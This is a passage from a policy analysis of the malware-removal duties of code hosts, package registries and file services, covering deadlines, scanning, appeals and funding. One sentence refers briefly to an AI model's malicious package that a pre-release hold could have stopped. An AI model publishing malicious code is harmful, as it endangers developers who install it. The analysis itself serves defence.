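### Is malware easier to judge than other content?

The law sets much stricter deadlines for removing other kinds of content. A 2021 EU regulation gives hosts one hour to remove terrorist content. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which platforms have had to follow since May 2026, gives them 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent.

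The one-hour limit starts when a public authority sends a removal order, so the authority has already judged the content. A 48-hour limit starts when the victim sends a request, and the platform has to decide whether that request is valid. The platform can't tell from a picture whether the person consented, so it relies heavily on the victim's statement.

Malware is usually easier to judge because the evidence is in the file. A reviewer can read the code, run it in a sandbox and see it send passwords to a stranger, without weighing a political message or guessing at a relationship. PyPI's staff needed less than a minute for most of the cases they closed within a day. But some cases are harder to judge than a photograph, because the payload may be encrypted or on another service, and the same program may be a legitimate testing tool in one repository and malware in another.

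Wrongly blocking a popular library can break thousands of other people's programs, whereas wrongly removing a picture mainly affects the person who posted it. However, a host can quarantine a package and restore it an hour later.

A 48-hour limit would have changed little at PyPI, which handled 92% of reports within 24 hours in 2025. PyPI would have missed a one-hour limit, counted from the first report, twice in March 2026, by 13 minutes with LiteLLM and by almost an hour with telnyx. Neither limit would have shortened the time before anyone reported the malware.

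### Duties by jurisdiction and platform

| Law | Commercial code host or registry (GitHub, npm) | Non-profit registry (PyPI) | File-sharing service (Google Drive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Take notices, explain removals, hear appeals, give trusted flaggers priority, publish reports | Take notices and explain removals; probably too small for most other duties | Take notices, explain removals and publish reports; hear appeals only if it is also a platform |
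| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | None as a host; must report attacks on its own commercial software | None as a host; lighter duties as a steward from December 2027 | None as a host; must report attacks on its own commercial software |
| US, Section 230 and computer-crime law | No general duty to remove malware; must not help attackers intentionally | Same | Same |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Assess risks, remove illegal content swiftly once aware of it, handle complaints | Same, adjusted for size and risk | Same |
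| India, intermediary rules | Resolve malware complaints within 36 hours; obey official removal orders within three | Same on paper, but hard to enforce | Same as for commercial code hosts |

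## Which further duties are reasonable

Outside India, laws that cover malware set no deadline in hours for removing it, and an American host can usually ignore a report without being liable for the harm. Much of what platforms do about malware, including npm's five-minute hold, is voluntary. Whether anyone should demand more of them, through new law, a funder's conditions or public pressure, depends on what the platform knows, what only it can do, how burdensome the duty is and how much harm mistakes would cause.

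### Four tests for a fair duty

A duty to act on known malware is easier to justify than a duty to search for it. A host that has received a link and a scan result knows about the malware, but it would be unfair to punish a file service for not knowing about malware inside an encrypted archive it stores.

Platforms can take some actions that nobody else can. Nobody outside npm can stop a package between upload and release, and usually only Google can see what else is in the Drive account behind a malicious file. Developers can set a dependency cooldown themselves, so there is less reason to require the registry to impose one.

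The cost of a duty should be judged against the platform's resources. Michael Winser of the Alpha-Omega fund estimates that one more security specialist costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year. That is 3–5% of the Python Software Foundation's budget of about $5 million, but a negligible expense for Microsoft.

The harm from wrongly restricting an upload depends on how many people rely on it and whether the platform can reverse the decision. Hiding a three-hour-old package with no users does almost no damage, but freezing LiteLLM would break builds at thousands of companies.

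Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a malicious package, that is often the registry, which can block the file once, whereas thousands of users would each have to notice it. But the registry that can stop an attack most cheaply may have no money, so the rule doesn't settle who should pay.

### The case for stricter duties

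OpenSourceMalware makes the clearest case that registries should do more because they can. Users try to filter what a registry delivers with cooldowns, company firewalls and lock files, but only the registry can keep a malicious package from ever becoming installable.

Some hosts are also very rich but have little incentive to remove malware. When GitHub leaves malware up, other people suffer nearly all the harm, while its owner, Microsoft, loses a little reputation if anyone notices.

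In August 2026 a customer told the developer of a data-cleaning program that somebody had put an imitation on GitHub under the product's name and logo. Successful Software's *Github has not removed malicious imitation software after 3 weeks* (2026) is the developer's account. He reported the imitation on August 31 and got an automatic reply. On September 10 he added that VirusTotal's scanners had flagged the Mac installer and that its background image encouraged people to ignore malware warnings. Nobody had answered by September 23, and he published a blog post the next day. GitHub removed the page about ten minutes after the post reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

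GitHub can also act quickly without public embarrassment. In June, a worm called Miasma infected Microsoft's own projects on the site. GitHub disabled 73 repositories in under two minutes after automatic alarms went off, according to Dutch IT Channel's *GitHub haalt ruim 70 Microsoft-repositories offline na worm-infectie*. The alarms made that case easier in one way, but the developer had given GitHub a scan result that someone could have read in a minute.

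### The case against

A fine for missing a deadline would hurt PyPI far more than GitHub, because it would come out of the donations that pay for PyPI's only full-time safety engineer. PyPI could protect itself by making publishing harder, for example by requiring identity documents or a fee. That would shut out students, people who need to stay anonymous and anyone without the required documents, while a criminal with a stolen identity could still publish.

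Penalties also encourage hosts to remove too much. A host that loses money when it misses malware but loses nothing when it wrongly deletes a project will delete whenever it is in doubt. Security researchers would suffer first, since their work looks most like malware.

Stricter rules may also push attackers to other services, which is a good objection to some duties and a poor one to others. The command "npm install" fetches packages from npm, so an attacker who wants to reach npm's users has to publish there. But a payload can sit on any server, so stricter rules at GitHub may only move it to Catbox. Even that helps a little, because a company can block an obscure file host much more easily than it can block GitHub. It would be worse if attackers moved to small registries, where there may be nobody on duty.

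None of these objections is a strong reason to excuse Microsoft from answering a malware report within a day, but together they make a nearly decisive case against fining PyPI for taking longer.

### The voluntary standard for registries

The most detailed existing standard is *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024), which a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It sets out four security levels, which CISA (2024) describes as voluntary. Level 0 means very little security, and every registry should be working towards at least level 1. The table gives the main requirements of levels 1 to 3.

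| Level | Accounts and publishing | Malware and removal | The installer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed email addresses, support for two-factor codes, a published account-recovery policy | Steps against typosquatting | Lets users pin exact versions |
| 2 | Compulsory two-factor authentication for critical packages, such as the top 1% by downloads | Reports through the website, the installer and an API; scans for known malware; no reuse of a deleted package's name and version | Warns of known vulnerabilities |
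| 3 | Compulsory two-factor authentication for every maintainer, short-lived publishing credentials, support for attestations | Machine-readable malware advisories, a public log of events, regular security reviews | Lists a program's components and can update vulnerable ones |

Cable and Steindler call level 3 "more aspirational", especially for smaller registries. They suggest that registries use the levels to find gaps and write grant applications, which may be the best use of them. OpenSSF also argued, in remarks that Vulners reproduces, that simple measures such as a documented account-recovery policy can bring real improvements.

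PyPI shows why a single grade would mislead. It requires two-factor authentication for all users and supports trusted publishing and attestations, which are all level 3 measures. But it dropped its own malware scanner in 2022 and relies heavily on outside researchers, so it may fall short of level 2 on scanning.

The standard is stronger on account security than on the response to an attack. It sets a goal of 90 days for fixing flaws in the registry itself but no response time for malware reports, so a registry could reach level 3 and still take six weeks to read a report. It also doesn't require registries to search for the rest of a campaign, hear appeals or publish results. A registry can meet the scanning requirement by looking for known code and file fingerprints, but malware that AI rewrites for each upload would get past those checks. The levels apply to package registries, so they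 don't cover GitHub's repositories or Google Drive.

### What critics want from npm

OpenSourceMalware wants npm to name its scanning engine or partner, say when it began scanning packages before release, and publish its catch rate, false-positive rate and appeal times. It also asks for a proper definition of dual-use packages, an approved way for researchers to test the scanner, and a regular report on what npm has blocked.

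npm should be able to publish most of this. A start date gives attackers nothing useful, and npm can measure its appeal times exactly. It has a better excuse for not naming the engine, because an attacker who could buy the same product could test malware against it in private.

A catch rate is harder to publish accurately, because npm can't count the malware it hasn't found. Suppose it blocks 9,000 malicious packages in a month and by the end of the next month has removed 1,000 others that got through. Its catch rate appears to be 90%. If it finds another 500 from the same month over the following half-year, the rate falls to about 86%. npm could report each month's rate after 30 days and again after a year.

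Appeals alone understate the false-positive rate, so npm should have someone re-examine a random sample of blocked packages.

### Exploit research and other dual-use code

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Defenders use exploits to test whether their own systems are vulnerable, and attackers use the same code to break in.

GitHub's rules on malware and exploits date from a dispute in March 2021, when it removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's mail server Exchange. Critics pointed out that Microsoft owned GitHub and had already released a fix. Defenders of the removal answered that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched and under attack. That June, GitHub rewrote its policy to allow research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, while banning use of the site in direct support of attacks that cause technical harm. In rare cases of widespread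 abuse, GitHub may restrict access to a particular copy, usually by requiring visitors to log in, and remove it only as a last resort. The policy treats npm differently, as a place to install and run code rather than do research.

A harder case came in June 2026, when a researcher called bikini published exploits for at least 15 products without warning their makers, according to SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026). Attackers were already using at least two of the flaws. Some of the findings were minor, but other people confirmed serious flaws in libssh2, a library for secure connections, and Gitea, a program for running a private code host. The researcher claimed to have found flaws with AI models, including GPT-5.5 Codex. The GitHub repository has since disappeared, and SC Media doesn't say whether GitHub or the researcher removed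 it.

The argument for removal is that the products' makers had no time to prepare a fix, so each exploit worked against every user on the day it appeared. The longer an exploit stayed online, the more attackers also obtained it, including unskilled ones who could not have written it.

However, administrators needed the code to find out whether they were exposed and to write rules that detect attacks. Removing it also doesn't delete existing copies, and determined attackers probably made theirs on the first day. Gitea has since released patches and libssh2's developers have adopted a fix, so the public code now helps defenders more than it did at first. A host that removes exploits whenever they embarrass a software company would also have a conflict of interest, which is especially serious at GitHub when the company is Microsoft, its owner.

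Under the 2021 policy, publishing an exploit without warning isn't in itself a reason for removal. GitHub would need evidence that attackers were using its site in the attacks, for instance that their tools fetched the exploit from the repository each time. A short restriction until fixes came out would also have been defensible, although it would have achieved little once copies had spread. If GitHub did remove the repository, it should say so and explain why, so that researchers know what the rule is.

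Hosts could settle many dual-use cases by asking whether the code attacks the person who downloads it. A package that secretly steals passwords during installation does, whatever its author's motives. GitHub can leave up exploits, which don't attack the downloader, unless there is evidence of abuse. By the same standard, npm can fairly remove a researcher's dependency confusion test if it sends data from the machine of somebody who never agreed to the test, even if the researcher is honest. OpenSourceMalware mentions a package from November 2025 that targeted GitHub's own repositories and turned out to be a security exercise. npm could offer registered test names for this kind of work, so that its reviewers know whom to ask.

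### A report channel and a deadline

A useful report channel sends each report to someone who can act on it, and moves the report to a faster queue when new evidence arrives. The developer of the real data-cleaning program first reported the fake one as an imitation, which is largely a trademark matter and can wait. The evidence of malware came ten days later. If GitHub had then moved the report to a faster queue and decided within 24 hours, the installer would have come down on September 11 instead of September 24. The benefit may have been small, since the developer thought that only people trying to avoid paying for a licence were likely to download it.

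Any service can afford a form for reporting malware and someone to read the reports. Even a tiny file host shouldn't accept programs from strangers if it can't check those reports once a day.

A 24-hour target is good enough for fake repositories but much too slow for hijacked libraries. In the LiteLLM attack, meeting a one-hour target would have prevented perhaps 9,000 of the 119,000 malicious downloads. That requires staff on call around the clock, which Winser estimates would cost a registry $300,000 to $500,000 a year. It is fair to expect npm to meet the one-hour target for packages with more than, say, a million downloads a week. PyPI already handles most reports within a day and could make that a public goal, without penalties, until someone funds overnight staff.

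The deadline should apply to a first, reversible decision. Even a reversible decision can do damage. GitHub's two-minute response to Miasma broke developers' automated builds around the world. InternetUA's *Хакери заразили код Microsoft вірусом для крадіжки паролів* (2026) reports that Microsoft had restored some repositories after a review while others stayed closed. A host could reduce such damage by freezing a repository at its last clean version, so that builds can continue without the attacker's changes.

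### Searching for the rest of a campaign

On August 17, 2026, a developer known as mrveiss reported a fake copy of a popular tool for turning books into agent skills. GitHub removed the repository and its owner's account six days later. In *The one you reported is gone. This one is still up*, mrveiss describes comparing every repository of the same name with the original on August 29 and finding a second fake. It had been on GitHub since July 30 and was still there on September 14.

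A search by project name would have found the second impostor. A search for the first impostor's malware or account would have missed it, because it carried a different payload and apparently belonged to a different attacker. Of the 90 other copies mrveiss checked, only one contained an archive, which was harmless, so one person at GitHub could have checked the few archives in an afternoon.

The second impostor's archive contained the same combination of launcher, Lua interpreter and disguised program as the FakeGit archives. GitHub could have searched the whole site for that combination, but outsiders can't, because GitHub has no search by file fingerprint and doesn't index the contents of archives. mrveiss also found that new, obscure accounts may be missing from GitHub's code search.

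This duty best meets the four tests at GitHub, which already knows what the malware looks like and can search for it better than anyone else. Searching also takes little work compared with handling each copy as a separate report. Mistakes are manageable if a person checks a sample before any mass removal. PyPI already has tools to list and quarantine everything a user owns. A small file service can at least refuse files identical to ones it has removed.

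The search should also cover stolen credentials. Attackers had already broken into one of the Microsoft projects, Durable Task, in mid-May. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, blames the June compromise on credentials that somebody forgot to change. GitHub can't change a project's cloud passwords, but it can cancel the tokens it issued and refuse new releases until the owner has replaced the other credentials.

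### Scanning before release

A hold at PyPI could have stopped the Anthropic model's malicious package before anyone ran it. A hold at npm would not have stopped the axios attackers from stealing an account, but a scan could have blocked the poisoned release if it had recognised the malicious dependency, as Socket's scan did.

npm already holds new packages, so the remaining question is how well it does so. A language model could read every PyPI release cheaply, but Winser's estimate for a complete detection system that runs around the clock is $500,000 to $2 million a year. That makes a hold at PyPI a sensible project for a funder and an unfair legal requirement today.

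GitHub could scan programs and archives when somebody attaches them to a release or links to them from a README, and hide the download until the scan is done. That would cover the fake data-cleaning program and the FakeGit archives without delaying ordinary work. Holding every change to 500 million repositories for a scan wouldn't be sensible, since programmers save work many times a day and most of it never reaches the public. A cloud drive could scan a program in the same way when a user makes it public, and leave private files alone.

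### Warning people who already have the malware

Some of the packages in the MALFEX campaign had no malware advisory. When a registry removes a package, it already has the name, versions and dates, and software can turn these into an advisory in the standard format. Even a small registry could do this, so advisories should move from level 3 to level 2 of the OpenSSF standard.

Notifying affected users directly is harder. After the Miasma attack, Microsoft began contacting a limited number of customers it knew had downloaded the malicious content, according to InternetUA. This is a useful precedent for hosts that know who their users are. GitHub could notify logged-in users who downloaded a malicious file from a release, but a registry can usually reach only the maintainers of dependent packages. Requiring registries to track every anonymous download just to send warnings would be unreasonable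 because it would greatly reduce privacy.

### Appeals

A duty to review appeals makes a platform spend time on some of its mistakes. If npm wrongly blocked 30 packages a day, a third of the publishers appealed and each appeal took half an hour, npm would spend five hours a day on appeals. With ten times as many wrongful blocks, it would spend 50 hours a day, which gives it a reason to improve its scanner before it blocks more packages.

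An ordinary maintainer whose release npm blocks needs to know when a decision will come. Microsoft got some of its repositories back quickly, but it owns GitHub and could presumably reach the people in charge. Two working days seems fair for an established project, with a faster route if the blocked release fixes a security flaw, and a week seems fair for a brand-new package. PyPI can meet a similar standard because it quarantines few harmless projects. For a small file service, offering a second review by email would be enough.

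### Public statistics

If npm had published the start date of its new scan, the public would know whether the scan failed to stop the August flood or hadn't started yet. The public also has no way to know whether GitHub's handling of the fake data-cleaning program was a rare failure or a typical one. Regular statistics on response times would show which it was.

Publishing figures on malware reports would take a registry perhaps a few days' work a year. Small services could publish just the number of reports they received and the median time they took to act.

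The table lists what seems fair to expect of each kind of platform. A "duty" is something a law or regulator could reasonably enforce, and a "goal" is something to aim for as money allows.

| Candidate | Large commercial host | Non-profit registry | Small service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working report channel | Duty | Duty | Duty, in simple form |
| First decision within 24 hours | Duty; one hour for hijacked popular packages | Public goal | Goal |
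| Search after a confirmed find | Duty | Goal, with the tools it has | Refuse identical files |
| Scanning before release | Duty for packages and public downloads | Goal, if funded | Refuse programs or use a free scanner |
| Advisories | Duty for registries | Duty, if the software is automatic | Not suited to most |
| Notices to known downloaders | Duty | Only to dependent projects | No |
| Appeals | Duty, with a deadline | Duty, with a looser deadline | A second look |
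| Public statistics | Duty | Duty, in short form | Two numbers a year |

### Who should pay

Microsoft and Google can pay for their own services. Non-profit registries have been asking for help since September 2025, when eight organisations, including those behind PyPI, Maven Central, crates.io and Packagist (the PHP registry), signed the open letter *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). They wrote that a small number of organisations pay most of the bills while most large commercial users pay nothing. Automated builds make this worse by repeatedly downloading the same packages instead of keeping a copy.

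The letter proposed three sources of money. Companies could pay in proportion to their use or in exchange for a strategic benefit. Registries could keep ordinary access free and charge heavy users for faster or more reliable service. They could also sell extras such as usage statistics. The letter set no prices and left each registry to choose for itself.

In May 2026 the registries formed a working group under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Rust Foundation (2026) lists the group's aims as new funding models, shared defence against attacks, common policies and public education about registries' finances. A second letter, from OpenSSF, called for commercial users to become paying customers. GitHub signed neither letter, although the first names it as npm's backer.

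Customers replied on September 16 with OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026), in which the companies on its governing board accept that the current funding model is no longer sustainable and "intend to participate" in new ones as enterprise customers. Woollacott's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (2026) lists GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype among those that signed. The signatories rightly link steady income to malware scanning, quarantine and guaranteed response times, but so far their pledge is only an intention to buy.

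The statement also includes an unreliable figure of 1.8 million malicious packages found so far in 2026. That is almost certainly Sonatype's total over many years, which had already reached about 1.35 million by the end of March.

Voluntary giving has raised much less than registries need. The Open Source Pledge asks companies for $2,000 a year for each developer they employ, and its former organiser told RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that it had raised $7.2 million. Companies send this money directly to maintainers and foundations of their choice. Winser's rough budget of $5 million a year for each of ten large registries comes to $50 million a year. Alpha-Omega, which has paid for registry security staff and audits since 2022, wants the registries to become financially self-sustaining.

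In *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (2026), a former npm employee argues that registries should charge companies a compulsory fee and automatically pass a share to maintainers. Projects that tried to restrict free use through their licences, such as Elasticsearch and Redis, lost ground to free copies run by others. But companies already pay firms such as JFrog and Docker for registry services.

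Sonatype's *From Abuse to Alignment* reports that 1% of internet addresses account for 83% of the use of Maven Central, though one address can belong to a cloud provider with many customers. A charge for heavy use could be small, since $50 million spread over the 10 trillion downloads that OpenSSF expects in 2026 comes to $5 per million downloads. Much of that traffic goes to npm, which Microsoft already funds, so the other registries would need to charge more.

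Heavy downloaders could avoid a charge by keeping their own copies, but commercial publishers would find a publishing fee harder to avoid because their customers install from the registry. According to the 2025 letter, companies use public registries to deliver software that works only as part of a paid product, which saves them the cost of a delivery network. A fee for publishing such products wouldn't affect volunteers.

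Under any such deal, registries should keep scanning, quarantine and malware advisories free for everyone, and sell reliability, statistics and support. If paying companies got malware warnings first, students and small firms would go on installing the malware after those companies had been warned. Paid accounts would also give registries contact addresses for some of their largest users, so they could notify them directly.

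Small registries may never have enough commercial users to support themselves through fees. Governments have a better reason to fund those, because public agencies depend on the same software, and they could use the OpenSSF levels to decide what to pay for. GitHub could help at little expense by sharing its fingerprints of confirmed malware and payload addresses, since the same campaigns often publish on several registries. Developers don't depend on small free file hosts as they do on PyPI, so an owner who can't afford to deal with malware can stop accepting programs and continue hosting pictures.
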